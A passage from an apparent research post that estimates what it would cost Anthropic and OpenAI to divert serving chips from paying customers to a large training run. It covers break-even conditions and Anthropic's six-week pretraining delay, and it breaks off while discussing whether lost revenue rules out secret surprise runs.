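No developer publishes how its serving fleet divides among these uses, so the sizes in the last six rows are assumptions, and the prices are calculated from them. At $9 an hour each, 1.3 million chips bring in $11.7 million an hour. The table uses the earlier guess that subscribers use 40% of the chips, which earn $4.70 an hour each. The other 79% of revenue must come from batch, pay-as-you-go and reserved work, which together use another 40% of the chips. If batch jobs sell at half price, the rest of that work earns about $19 per chip-hour. It would earn nearer $12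 if no chips were idle or serving free users.

A company would give up research computing first, because stopping an experiment loses no sales. But that research can still be valuable. Anthropic limited its subscribers in the spring of 2026 while research took around two-thirds of its computing, so it evidently thought much of that research was worth more than the business it was turning away. The estimates below count only what a company loses from customers and leave out the value of delayed research, so they cover only part of what a big run costs.

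### New data centers

A company can also use a new data center for training before it opens the site to customers. It gives up future revenue, but existing customers don't face slower requests or lower usage limits, and the company owes them no credits. Microsoft and Google mostly did this when they favored their own research over their cloud businesses.

Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of computing agreements that start in 2026 or 2027. If the company's fleet doubles over the next year, it will have an average of about 440,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity over the first 90 days. If the fleet grows fourfold again, the average will be about 920,000. Run B, the larger of the two reference runs, needs 1.6 million chips for 90 days, so new sites could supply a quarter or more of those chips.

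The revenue those chips would have earned depends on how quickly customers would have filled them. If customers are already waiting, a new site fills at once, and the company loses around $9 an hour by holding it back. If steadily growing demand would have filled the site over 90 days, it would have been half full on average during that time, and the loss is around $4.50 an hour. If sales have stalled, the loss is close to zero.

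At $4.50, new capacity is no cheaper per hour than capacity taken from subscribers. A company would still prefer to use it, because subscribers who lose service may cancel. But some businesses that wanted to sign up will go to a competitor, and a few will stay there.

### Lending idle chips overnight

Demand for AI models rises and falls during the day, so a company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour has spare chips at other times. The most detailed public account of how to use them comes from Runway, which makes AI tools for generating video. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026), written by two Runway engineers, describes a system that moves chips from customers to researchers in the evening and returns them before the morning peak.

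Runway's traffic is highest at about 9 a.m. Eastern time and lowest at about 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak. Moving a server between the customer-facing cluster and the research cluster takes 20 to 60 minutes, because the software has to shut it down in one and rebuild it in the other. Runway therefore sets the number of chips in advance for each of five periods in the week, such as weekday nights and the weekday morning peak.

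To decide how many chips each model gets, the software takes the last seven days of requests for each model. It adds chips one at a time to the model whose queue most needs them, then replays the week's traffic in a simulation. It stops when 98% of requests would start within the target waiting time. Researchers can use the remaining chips.

A company has to keep some spare chips for customers, because waiting times rise steeply as chips get busier. In the standard formula that Dorsey and Kafonek use, the expected wait is about 10 times the length of a job when chips are busy 90% of the time, and 20 times at 95%. Larger fleets need a smaller share of spare chips, since random bursts in demand tend to cancel out. A pool of four chips can safely run at about 70%, and one of 400 at more than 95%. A company with a million serving chips could therefore lend nearly all of its idle ones to training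 if it could predict demand well.

Runway reports that it now needs fewer chips for customers, that customers wait less, and that on one night it handed an entire block of servers to research. It gives no total for the hours gained. These results show that lending chips to research works at a company much smaller than Anthropic, but not how much a large one would gain.

If demand follows a smooth daily wave whose low point is half its peak, a fleet sized for the peak is a quarter idle on average. At Anthropic, that would be roughly 325,000 chips, or 700 million H100-hours over 90 days. This is twice what Run A, the smaller reference run, needs, and a fifth of what Run B needs.

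The table assumes 130,000 because Anthropic probably uses many of these hours already. Axios reports, citing one unnamed source, that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. The report doesn't specify whether the company pauses whole training runs during the day or only delays smaller jobs until the evening.

### Why a large run can't simply use the night

Chips that are free for eight hours suit small jobs better than one continuous run. When customers need a borrowed server back, Runway's software stops any research job on it and queues the job to run again later. Important work stays on a separate set of research servers that Runway never lends to customers.

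A large training run is much harder to interrupt. Its chips exchange results constantly, so if the company removes a tenth of them at 8 a.m., the others have to stop too. The company must save the model, divide the work among the remaining chips and restart, then do the same in the evening when the chips are added back. The two changes together take 40 minutes to two hours of every night. The idle chips may also be scattered over many data centers.

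The company can get around this in two ways. It can move its interruptible experiments onto idle serving chips at night and give the run full-time use of the research chips those experiments occupied. It can also split the run. In reinforcement learning, serving chips could plausibly generate the model's attempts at tasks overnight with little change to their software, while a fixed group of chips updates the model. In the central estimate, half of the 130,000 idle chips are useful to a run, mostly through the first method.

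Quiet nights also reduce the revenue a company loses by taking chips for the whole day, since it wasn't using all of them at night. If demand follows the same smooth wave, a company that removes a tenth of its serving chips turns customers away only near the peak and loses about 2.6% of its sales. This would fit Anthropic's decision in the spring to limit subscribers only during the busiest hours. But if Anthropic's accounts already count chip hours lent out at night as research, the $9 average covers only the hours when chips were serving customers, and much of the saving disappears. The estimates below leave out this saving, so they may be somewhat too high.

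### Taking capacity from customers

Delaying batch jobs frees limited capacity for a 90-day training run, because Anthropic can move them from the afternoon to the night but can't put them off for three months. A job that waits until night also takes an idle chip that an experiment could have used. Over the full run, delaying batch jobs and lending idle chips therefore largely use the same hours.

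A company that cuts free use loses revenue only later, when fewer free users become subscribers. The loss may come sooner at OpenAI, which, according to Sacra, has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan.

For subscribers, the estimate counts the full $4.70 an hour as lost from the first day. This overstates lost sales for at least the first month, before many subscribers can cancel.

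A company would be much more reluctant to cut businesses that pay for what they use, because a few of them supply a large share of its revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and Rijo reports that about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million in a year. Anthropic would presumably protect all of these and limit smaller accounts first. It could also enforce its rules more strictly by cutting off customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms, which it could do without breaching a contract. Anthropic estimates that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue.

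Reserved customers come last, because they could claim damages.

### The bill for the two runs

The next table shows the total cost of each run over 90 days, at 40% of the chips' peak speed. In the low case for Run B, the company takes all the chips it needs from its research pool. In the central case, it takes a third of the pool, a share within the range OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.5. It then holds back 200,000 new chips, uses half of its idle ones, halves free use, and gets the rest by limiting subscribers' use.

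In the high cases, the company protects its research and has no new or idle chips to use. It also frees whole data centers too quickly to choose which customers lose service, so every chip-hour costs it the average $9 in revenue. All chip numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Run A, low and central | Run A, high | Run B, low | Run B, central | Run B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
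| From research | 0.16 (5% of pool) | none | 1.61 (46%) | 1.17 (33%) | 0.88 (25%) |
| New capacity kept from sale, at $4.50 | none | none | none | 0.20 | none |
| Idle chips and free users, at $0 | none | none | none | 0.13 | none |
| Subscribers, at $4.70 | none | none | none | 0.11 | none |
| Customers of every kind, at $9 | none | 0.16 | none | none | 0.73 |
| Share of customer spending lost for good | none | 2% | none | 1% | 10% |
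| **Lost sales** | $0 | $3.1 billion | $0 | $3.1 billion | $14.2 billion |
| **Penalties** | $0 | $0.2 billion | $0 | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| **Lasting losses** | $0 | $2.4 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| **Expenses avoided** | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.2 billion | $0 |
| **Net cost** | $0 | $5.8 billion | $0 | $4.1 billion | $27.3 billion |

Lost sales are the number of chips times 2,160 hours times the price per hour. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

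The penalty figures assume that when the company takes chips from customers of every kind, a tenth of those chips were serving customers with reserved capacity, at $19 an hour. They also assume that the company has to cover the difference if a competitor charges those customers 30% more. Refunds aren't listed separately because lost sales already include them. In the central case, the company takes chips only from free users and subscribers, so it owes no penalties.

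The estimate of lasting losses applies the earlier method to October's revenue pace of $80 billion a year, so each 1% of spending lost for good costs $1.2 billion. In the central case, most of that 1% comes from subscribers who cancel, and the rest from businesses that wanted new capacity and signed with someone else.

The 2% and 10% in the high cases are guesses, because there is no good precedent for a three-month cut in service of 12%, as in Run A, or 56%, as in Run B. Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic fell 5% in June, but that followed the withdrawal of only two models for 19 days. If a quarter of spending left for good after the high version of Run B, the lasting loss would be about $31 billion.

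The only expense the company avoids is commission on sales through cloud marketplaces, which the central case puts at 9% of the sales lost on new capacity. Subscribers mostly buy directly from Anthropic, so limiting them saves no commission. Rent and electricity aren't savings because the company pays them either way.

### The same runs at OpenAI

OpenAI would lose much less than Anthropic. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI reaches the 7 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of the year and uses half of them to serve customers, each H100-equivalent serving customers earns about $1.60 an hour. That is less than the $2.10 that replacement chips cost Anthropic, so OpenAI would lose less by dropping the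 average customer than by renting replacement chips to keep serving them.

OpenAI's research pool would be about 3.5 million chips, the same as Anthropic's. If it gave a third of them to Run B, it would need another 440,000 from its serving fleet, or an eighth of that fleet. At $1.60 per chip per hour, those 440,000 chips would earn about $1.5 billion over 90 days. OpenAI would probably lose less than that, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and these free users may well use more than an eighth of the fleet.

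OpenAI may not have to cut anyone's service. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. If OpenAI bought chips for the sales it expected and a fifth of its serving fleet is idle as a result, it has 700,000 idle chips, more than the 440,000 it would need. Even if it had no idle chips, gave only a quarter of its research pool to the training run and cut service evenly across customers, the cost would be around $5 billion, including a permanent loss of 4% of spending.

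### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the central case for Run B at Anthropic, which costs $4.1 billion, and changes one input at a time. The share of spending lost for good stays at 1%, except in its own row and where the change leaves few customers without service. The highest cost estimates are therefore probably too low, since they involve deeper cuts.

| Input | Central value | Cheaper alternative | Costlier alternative |
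|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 90 days | 125 days: $0 | 60 days: $13 billion |
| Share of peak speed | 40% | 50%: close to $0 | 30%: $9.4 billion |
| Share of research pool used | one-third | half: $0 | one-quarter: $7.1 billion |
| Spending lost for good | 1% | none: $2.9 billion | 5%: $9.0 billion |
| Average revenue per H100-hour of serving | $9 | $6: $3.1 billion | $13: $5.4 billion |
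| Replacement chips | none | 310,000 at $2.10: $1.4 billion | |
| Serving share of the fleet | 27% | | half: $4.2 billion |

The three inputs at the top matter most because they determine how many chips the company needs beyond its research pool. In the central case, that pool supplies 73% of the chips and the other 27% come from elsewhere, so a run that is 10% larger needs 37% more chips from outside the pool. If Anthropic made Run B 27% smaller, it wouldn't have to take any chips from customers or new capacity.

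Efficiency could matter even more than the table suggests. If half of Run B's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, the run would need 4 million chips for 90 days. The whole serving fleet plus a third of the research pool would supply only about 2.5 million. On that third of the research pool alone, the run would take about ten months.

The $9 average was hard to estimate, but it affects the bill much less. The division of the fleet between serving and research hardly changes the bill, because two effects almost cancel out. With an even split, the research pool is smaller, so Run B needs more chips from customers, but the same revenue is spread over more serving chips, so each earns only about $4.90 an hour.

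Renting replacement chips would cut the bill by about two-thirds, because the company could keep its subscribers and open its new sites on time. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs don't use a great deal of the world's AI computing, but other tenants might not give up 310,000 chips within a few weeks at that price.

### A small share for long, or a large share briefly

In the central case, the training run takes about 950 million H100-hours from outside the research pool. The next table shows the lost sales if all of those hours come from Anthropic's existing serving fleet and none from new data centers.

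| Length | Chips taken | Share of serving fleet | Who loses service | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 220,000 | 17% | Half of free use and about a sixth of subscribers' use | $1.8 billion |
| 90 days | 440,000 | 34% | Half of free use and three-fifths of subscribers' use | $3.1 billion |
| 45 days | 880,000 | 68% | All free users, subscribers and batch customers, and some pay-as-you-go businesses | $5.4 billion |

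Taking the chips over 45 days rather than 180 triples the lost sales, because the company runs out of low-value work and has to cut service to customers who pay $19 an hour. Losses from customers who leave for good would probably more than triple, because a subscriber who can't use the service for six weeks will almost certainly find another. A subscriber whose allowance shrinks by a sixth may complain but stay, as most seem to have done during Anthropic's peak-hour limits.

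If the cut lasts less than about a month, subscribers get no refunds and the company can restore service before business customers can terminate their contracts for breach. But freeing the same number of chip-hours in that time would require diverting the whole serving fleet.

A longer run also gets more hours from the research pool, which the table doesn't count. Because of those extra hours, Run B loses no sales at 125 days. A company willing to wait longer for its new model can avoid most of the lost revenue.

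### Compared with the computing itself

At Anthropic's third-quarter average of $1.58 per H100-hour, Run A's computing costs about $550 million and Run B's about $5.5 billion. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour puts Run B at $5.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Most of this is rent that the company would owe even if it didn't divert the chips to training.

In the central case, the revenue lost by diverting chips from customers is about three-quarters of the cost of the computing. In the high cases the loss is far larger, because a chip serving customers earns nearly six times what it costs per hour. If Anthropic took all the chips for Run A from customers, it would lose $5.8 billion in business, about ten times the price of the run's computing. A company with 3.5 million research chips would have no good reason to do that, since it could use those chips instead.

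The central estimate of the bill for Run B is $4.1 billion, about 5% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at October's pace. The high estimate is about a third of yearly revenue. In the central estimate, $2.9 billion of the bill falls during the 90 days of the run, which is a little under half of the $6.6 billion in cash that Sacra reports Anthropic's operations generated in the first nine months of 2026.

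OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, a shortfall of $21 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Losing $1.5 billion of sales to Run B would add about 7% to a shortfall of that size.

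## What a company would have to gain for the cost to be worth it

A company gains from diverting chips to a training run if getting the new model sooner, or making it larger, is worth more than the business it loses. In the central estimate for Run B, Anthropic loses $4.1 billion by using 440,000 chips from outside its research pool. If it used only its 1.17 million research chips, the same run would take about 125 days instead of 90, so Anthropic gives up the $4.1 billion to finish about five weeks sooner.

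### The decision rule

A company should divert chips if:

chance that diversion makes a difference × value of that difference > net cost of diversion

The gain from diverting chips depends on the company's best alternative, which is rarely to have no new model. If the company could have a model that might bring in $50 billion five weeks later without taking chips from customers, diverting them gains only the value of having the model five weeks sooner. If the company could instead start at once with a run 27% smaller, the gain is whatever the extra computing adds to the model's quality.

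The chance of a gain matters because training runs can fail or produce a model hardly better than the last one. If getting the new model earlier makes a difference only half the time, it has to be worth $8.2 billion when it does.

Diversion also frees the company's research chips sooner, a benefit that the $4.1 billion leaves out. Without diversion, the run would take 125 days and keep 1.17 million chips from other research for another five weeks, or roughly 950 million H100-hours. At the $1.58 an hour that Anthropic paid in the third quarter of 2026, those hours cost about $1.5 billion. If the research is worth what the chips cost, the net cost of saving five weeks is $2.6 billion. The break-even figures below use the full $4.1 billion, so they are slightly too high.

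### Waiting for a larger fleet

The company could instead wait until its fleet has grown enough to do the whole run in 90 days without taking chips from customers. If its computing grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor k is:

months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A company that diverts enough chips to multiply a training run's computing by k can do a run of that size the same number of months earlier.

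| Increase in the run's computing | Fleet doubles each year | Fleet triples | Fleet quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 times (Run B with and without diversion) | 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 10 times (from Run A to Run B) | 40 months | 25 months | 20 months |

Waiting is a poor alternative for the increase in the first row. At fourfold growth, Anthropic would wait almost three months and then train for another three, finishing in almost six months. If it started now on the smaller number of chips, it would finish in about four months, because the chips would be training the whole time.

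Anthropic can't achieve the increase in the last row by diverting chips, because its whole fleet at the end of 2026 is only about four times the 1.17 million research chips in the central estimate. At fourfold annual growth, diversion could therefore gain it at most about a year, and only if it stopped serving customers altogether.

The growth rate of computing is uncertain because the best figures are for spending, which is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's chip prices rose by 30% in 2026, as market prices did, four times the spending bought only about 3.1 times as much computing, which means its computing doubled in 7.4 months.

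Fleet growth may also slow. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 run at less than twice the rate of its bill for the third quarter of 2026, although it will probably sign more contracts. A company whose fleet is growing slowly has more reason to divert chips to training, because it would have to wait longer for new ones.

### How much a well-run company loses by moving chips

A company that already divides its chips well loses little, on balance, by moving a few more of them from customers to training. Suppose the least valuable hour of serving on one chip earns $4.70 from subscribers. An extra hour of training on that chip should be worth about the same, because otherwise the company would already have gained by moving chips to whichever use was worth more. So for the first chip-hour it moves, the company gives up $4.70 of sales and gets about $4.70 worth of training.

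The loss per chip grows as the company diverts more chips, because it has to cut off customers who pay more, up to about $19 an hour, while each extra hour of training adds less to the model. Suppose, for example, that the gap between what customers would have paid and what the training is worth widens by $1 an hour for every 100,000 chips moved. Moving 100,000 chips for 90 days then costs a net $110 million or so. Moving four times as many costs about $1.7 billion, which is 16 times as much.

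This argument implies that $4.1 billion in lost business greatly overstates the harm to the company, since the training run is valuable too. It also implies that the company has no reason to divert chips unless an event, such as news of a rival's plans, raises the value of training faster than the company can rent more chips.

Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers should use similar amounts of computing to train a model and to run it. A developer can usually improve a model's answers either by training it more or by using more computing for each answer. It can also train a small model on far more text than usual, so that it matches a larger model but costs less to run. Erdil assumes, based on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, that a developer who uses ten times as much computing for training can use a tenth as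 much for serving, with no change in quality.

Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for serving. If it uses ten times as much for training and that cuts serving to 10, its total falls from 101 to 20. Another tenfold increase in training, to 100, cuts serving to 1 and brings the total back to 101. The total is lowest when training and serving use the same amount of compute.

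The same method works for other rates of exchange. Let T be the computing for training and I the computing for inference, and suppose that multiplying T by 10^β lets the developer divide I by 10^α. Then every pair (10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I) gives users the same quality. If T and I have the smallest sum of any such pair, the sum's rate of change at t = 0 must be zero, so αI = βT and training's share of the total is α ÷ (α + β). Training should get ten times as much computing as inference only if α is ten times β, and Erdil finds no evidence of so lopsided an exchange.

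At the one-for-one exchange rate, a company that uses T compute for training and I for inference could get the same quality with as little as 2√(TI) in total, so its split wastes T + I − 2√(TI).

| Training's share of the computing | Computing wasted |
|---|---|
| 50% | none |
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% |

Erdil's conclusion assumes that the exchange is available at the developer's current split, though developers may already have used up the known ways of making models cheaper to run. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance how much customers will use the model. Erdil leaves out falling chip prices, which favor serving because most of it happens later.

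The argument is about training a released model, which takes only a small part of a research budget. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs cost about $0.5 billion and serving cost $1.8 billion. Serving cost nearly four times as much, which is within the tenfold range that Erdil expects but far from equal.

A developer also has to choose the balance before it trains a model. During a 90-day diversion it serves customers with the models it already has, so the new model can't make up for the missing chips and saves computing only afterward. If diversion makes a run 1.38 times as large and the one-for-one exchange holds, the new model needs 27% less computing to give answers of the same quality. At October's pace, Anthropic spends perhaps $12 billion a year on serving customers, so it would save about $3.3 billion a year and recover the $4.1 billion in 15 months, by which time a newer model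 would probably have replaced this one.

A larger company gains more from a more efficient model, because the savings apply to more chips. In *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that doubling a developer's computing power more than doubles its output, since the developer can both train a more efficient model and run more copies of it. A company with many customers therefore has more reason to want a big training run, although it also has more sales to lose.

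### What Anthropic's six-week delay suggests

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, slightly more time than it would gain in the central estimate. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

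Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the central estimate of $4.1 billion for five weeks, six weeks would cost about $4.9 billion. Either Anthropic gave up about that much in value for the sake of safety, or six weeks are worth less to it and paying $4.1 billion for five would be foolish.

Anthropic probably lost less from the delay than it seems. If the run would have used 1.17 million chips, a six-week delay freed about 1.2 billion H100-hours for other research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. If so, Anthropic lost almost nothing by waiting, and the delay doesn't show how much it values time.

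Investors don't seem to have regarded six weeks as a serious loss. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, adding very roughly $115 billion to the company's value, though Amodei announced other policies at the same time. Some of the news may also have been old. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written digest of the October prospectus, reports that the prospectus had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month.

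The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a median estimate that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers still have their chips and their best existing models, so most of their work continues.

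By contrast, the group expects a much longer delay from another of Amodei's policies, waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a larger effect than a late start to one pretraining run because it slows every round of research, not just one part of one round.

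If the effect works the same way in reverse, bringing a pretraining run forward by five weeks would bring the most powerful capabilities forward by about two days. At a cost of $4.1 billion, that is about $2 billion for each day gained. The two-day estimate comes from a single model of AI progress that involves a lot of guesswork, and it doesn't include what a company might earn by selling the new model five weeks sooner.

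The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already given up some time for safety earlier in the year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach in July forced the company to pause its training. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, describing Anthropic's "temporary pace changes" in early September as a good first step. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

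Amodei has also written that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to serve its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, and is sometimes forced into its choices.

### Break-even points

A company might be much more eager to gain five weeks if it faced an emergency or an unusual opportunity. The table shows what would have to be true for Anthropic to break even in five such situations. The last column uses the high estimate for Run B. In that case, the run alone would take about 165 days on the quarter of the research pool that Anthropic uses, so diverting chips from customers gains about 11 weeks.

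| Situation | At $4.1 billion for five weeks | At $27.3 billion for 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to release a better model | The new model keeps 3.4% of customer spending that would otherwise leave for good | It keeps 22% |
| The new model speeds up AI research | It adds 120% to the pace of research | It adds 370% |
| The first company to reach some level keeps its lead | The chance of doubling the company's value rises by 0.3 percentage points | The chance rises by 2.1 points |
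| A law will soon limit training, at an unknown date in the next year | Missing the deadline would cost $43 billion | It would cost $133 billion |
| The government asks for the model | Refusing would cost the margin on four weeks of sales | It would cost the margin on half a year of sales |

These figures assume that the earlier model is certain to have the effect described. If the chance is one in two, they double.

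A new model could plausibly keep 3.4% of spending from moving to a rival's release, since Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by more than that after it withdrew Fable 5. But a 90-day training run followed by weeks of testing would finish too late to counter a release next month. It helps only if the company learns of the rival's plans several months ahead.

A company in a hurry may also prefer a smaller run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5 than for its predecessor partly because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time, and OpenAI faced too much competition to wait. Rivals can also respond. If OpenAI and Anthropic both cut service to their customers to gain five weeks, neither gets ahead of the other, and both lose revenue. Each would still be tempted to do it for fear that the other would. Axios sees a similar prisoner's dilemma in the companies'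 reluctance to slow down alone.

**AI that speeds up research.** The break-even figure assumes that research is worth what it costs. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on research computing in the third quarter and perhaps $1.6 billion on research staff, or about $680 million a week in total. Five weeks of research at that rate cost $3.4 billion, so the new model would have to speed up research by 120% to produce $4.1 billion of extra work in that time.

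The gain needed to justify the cost is hard to reach, because it is measured against the model the researchers already have. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods have a modest effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But research may be worth far more than it costs, and faster research should also produce the next model sooner. A company that believed it was close to a model that could do most of its research would not judge the value of five weeks by the cost of staff and chips.

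**A lasting lead.** *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's value when it joined the stock market at $1.3 trillion. If becoming the permanent leader would double that, even a slightly better chance of becoming one would pay for the diversion. A lasting lead is therefore the easiest of the five to use as a justification. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can measure a change of 0.3 percentage points in that chance, and an executive who wanted a large run could easily believe it would produce one.

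Finishing a few weeks earlier may not give a company a lasting lead. The leading companies have overtaken each other repeatedly, and five weeks is less than the usual gap between them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If the same is true of companies, one that wants to lead in 2028 should care more about how many chips it can rent by then than about finishing a run in April 2027 instead of May.

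A company that expected a law against very large training runs would want to finish one first. Such laws now seem plausible. Hashim and colleagues report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that a revised bill in Congress treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how American rules could control when developers reach a given level of capability, and Lifland favors capping the computing power companies use for AI research.

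Diversion helps only if the law takes effect in the five weeks between the two finishing dates. If the law is equally likely to take effect in any week of the next year, the chance of that is about 10%, so missing the deadline would have to cost the company $43 billion for diversion to be worth it. If there is only a 50% chance that any such law will take effect within the year, missing the deadline would have to cost $85 billion.

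How much a company gains by hurrying a training run also depends on the details of the law. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve its successors, so a company that finishes training early may still have to wait. He also wants government to be able to block a company from using a model internally, which could make a hurried run worthless. Anthropic moved its own pretraining from November to January, when a new Congress takes office, which suggests that it isn't racing to beat the law.

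**A government request.** A government may value the model for reasons unrelated to the company's sales. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that believed this would consider $4.1 billion a small price for the model.

Whether the training run was worth the cost would depend on what the government offered or threatened. A contract worth $4.1 billion would cover the central estimate. The threat of another order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June wouldn't be enough, because that order probably cost Anthropic less than $280 million in direct sales. The threat of an order that stopped all of its sales for a month would be enough. A binding legal order to train a model could also protect the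 company from some customers' claims, since contracts like OpenAI's excuse failures caused by events beyond the company's control. A company that agreed to a request voluntarily would probably not have that protection.

### Whether companies will keep more chips for themselves

The break-even points will change if AI takes over more of the research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading company shifts computing from customers to generating training data and automating its own research. A company should keep a chip for research once an AI researcher running on it does work worth more per hour than customers pay for the chip.

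Some developments in 2026 support this view. Axios reports that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Hashim and colleagues describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's development of new models, and somewhat less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company has made using AI to build better AI, or "closing the loop", the core of its business plan, and that it warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to put research ahead of sales.

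The argument against diverting chips is that sales pay for the next round of them. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Kahn, acknowledges that the company must increase revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments, even though it expects growth to slow. A company that gives up revenue for a training run may therefore have fewer chips for the run after that. At $1.58 an hour, the $4.1 billion Anthropic would give up could later rent 2.6 billion H100-hours, about 2.7 times the roughly 950 million that the diversion supplies now.

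The argument is weaker for Anthropic at the end of 2026 than for a company short of cash, because Anthropic has so much cash that a lack of chips limits it more than a lack of money. OpenAI depends more on outside funding and has less room to disappoint its funders, although its chips also earn less from customers.

Lost revenue can still be expensive if it leads investors to value the company less. As Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Parekh reports, some investors began discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Even a small part of that drop would far exceed the $4.1 billion, and shareholders would recover the loss only if the new model later proved worth the slower growth.

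Anthropic shareholders who disliked a costly training run could sell their shares, but they would have little power to stop it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

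## Whether the cost rules out a large training run kept secret

A training run is private if the company doesn't announce it. It is a surprise if it is much larger than outsiders expect from what they know of the company's research chips. The cost of taking chips from customers matters only for surprise runs, because a company loses no sales by keeping quiet about a run but may lose billions of dollars if the run needs more chips than it has for research.

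### Private runs are common

OpenAI acknowledged several unreleased models in 2026. In August it said it had halted training of an advanced model because of security and alignment concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). In September it decided not to release another model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Other companies, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, have also trained models they never released.

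Developers usually keep a model private for months while they train and test it, even if they later release it, so an unannounced run is weak evidence of anything unusual. A company can leave a model of any size unannounced, so outsiders who hear of one still need to know how many chips it used.

### The argument from lost revenue

The case against surprise runs has four premises:

1. A surprise run needs more chips than the company is willing to take from its own research.
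2. The other chips must come from paying customers, which costs billions of dollars.
3. The company would gain less than that from a larger or earlier model.
4. The people who control the company would turn down such a bad trade.

If all four are true, surprise runs are implausible. Each of them fails for some companies and some runs.

Whether research chips are enough for a secret run depends on how large a run outsiders expect. Suppose an outsider knows only that the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Run A. Run B is ten times larger and would shock them. Anthropic could finish it in 125 days on a third of its research pool without losing any sales.

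A better-informed outsider might assume that Anthropic will use a third of its research pool for 90 days, which implies a run of 3.6 × 10^27 operations. Run B would hardly surprise this outsider, because it is only 38% larger, which is within the error of the estimates. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 45% above the median.

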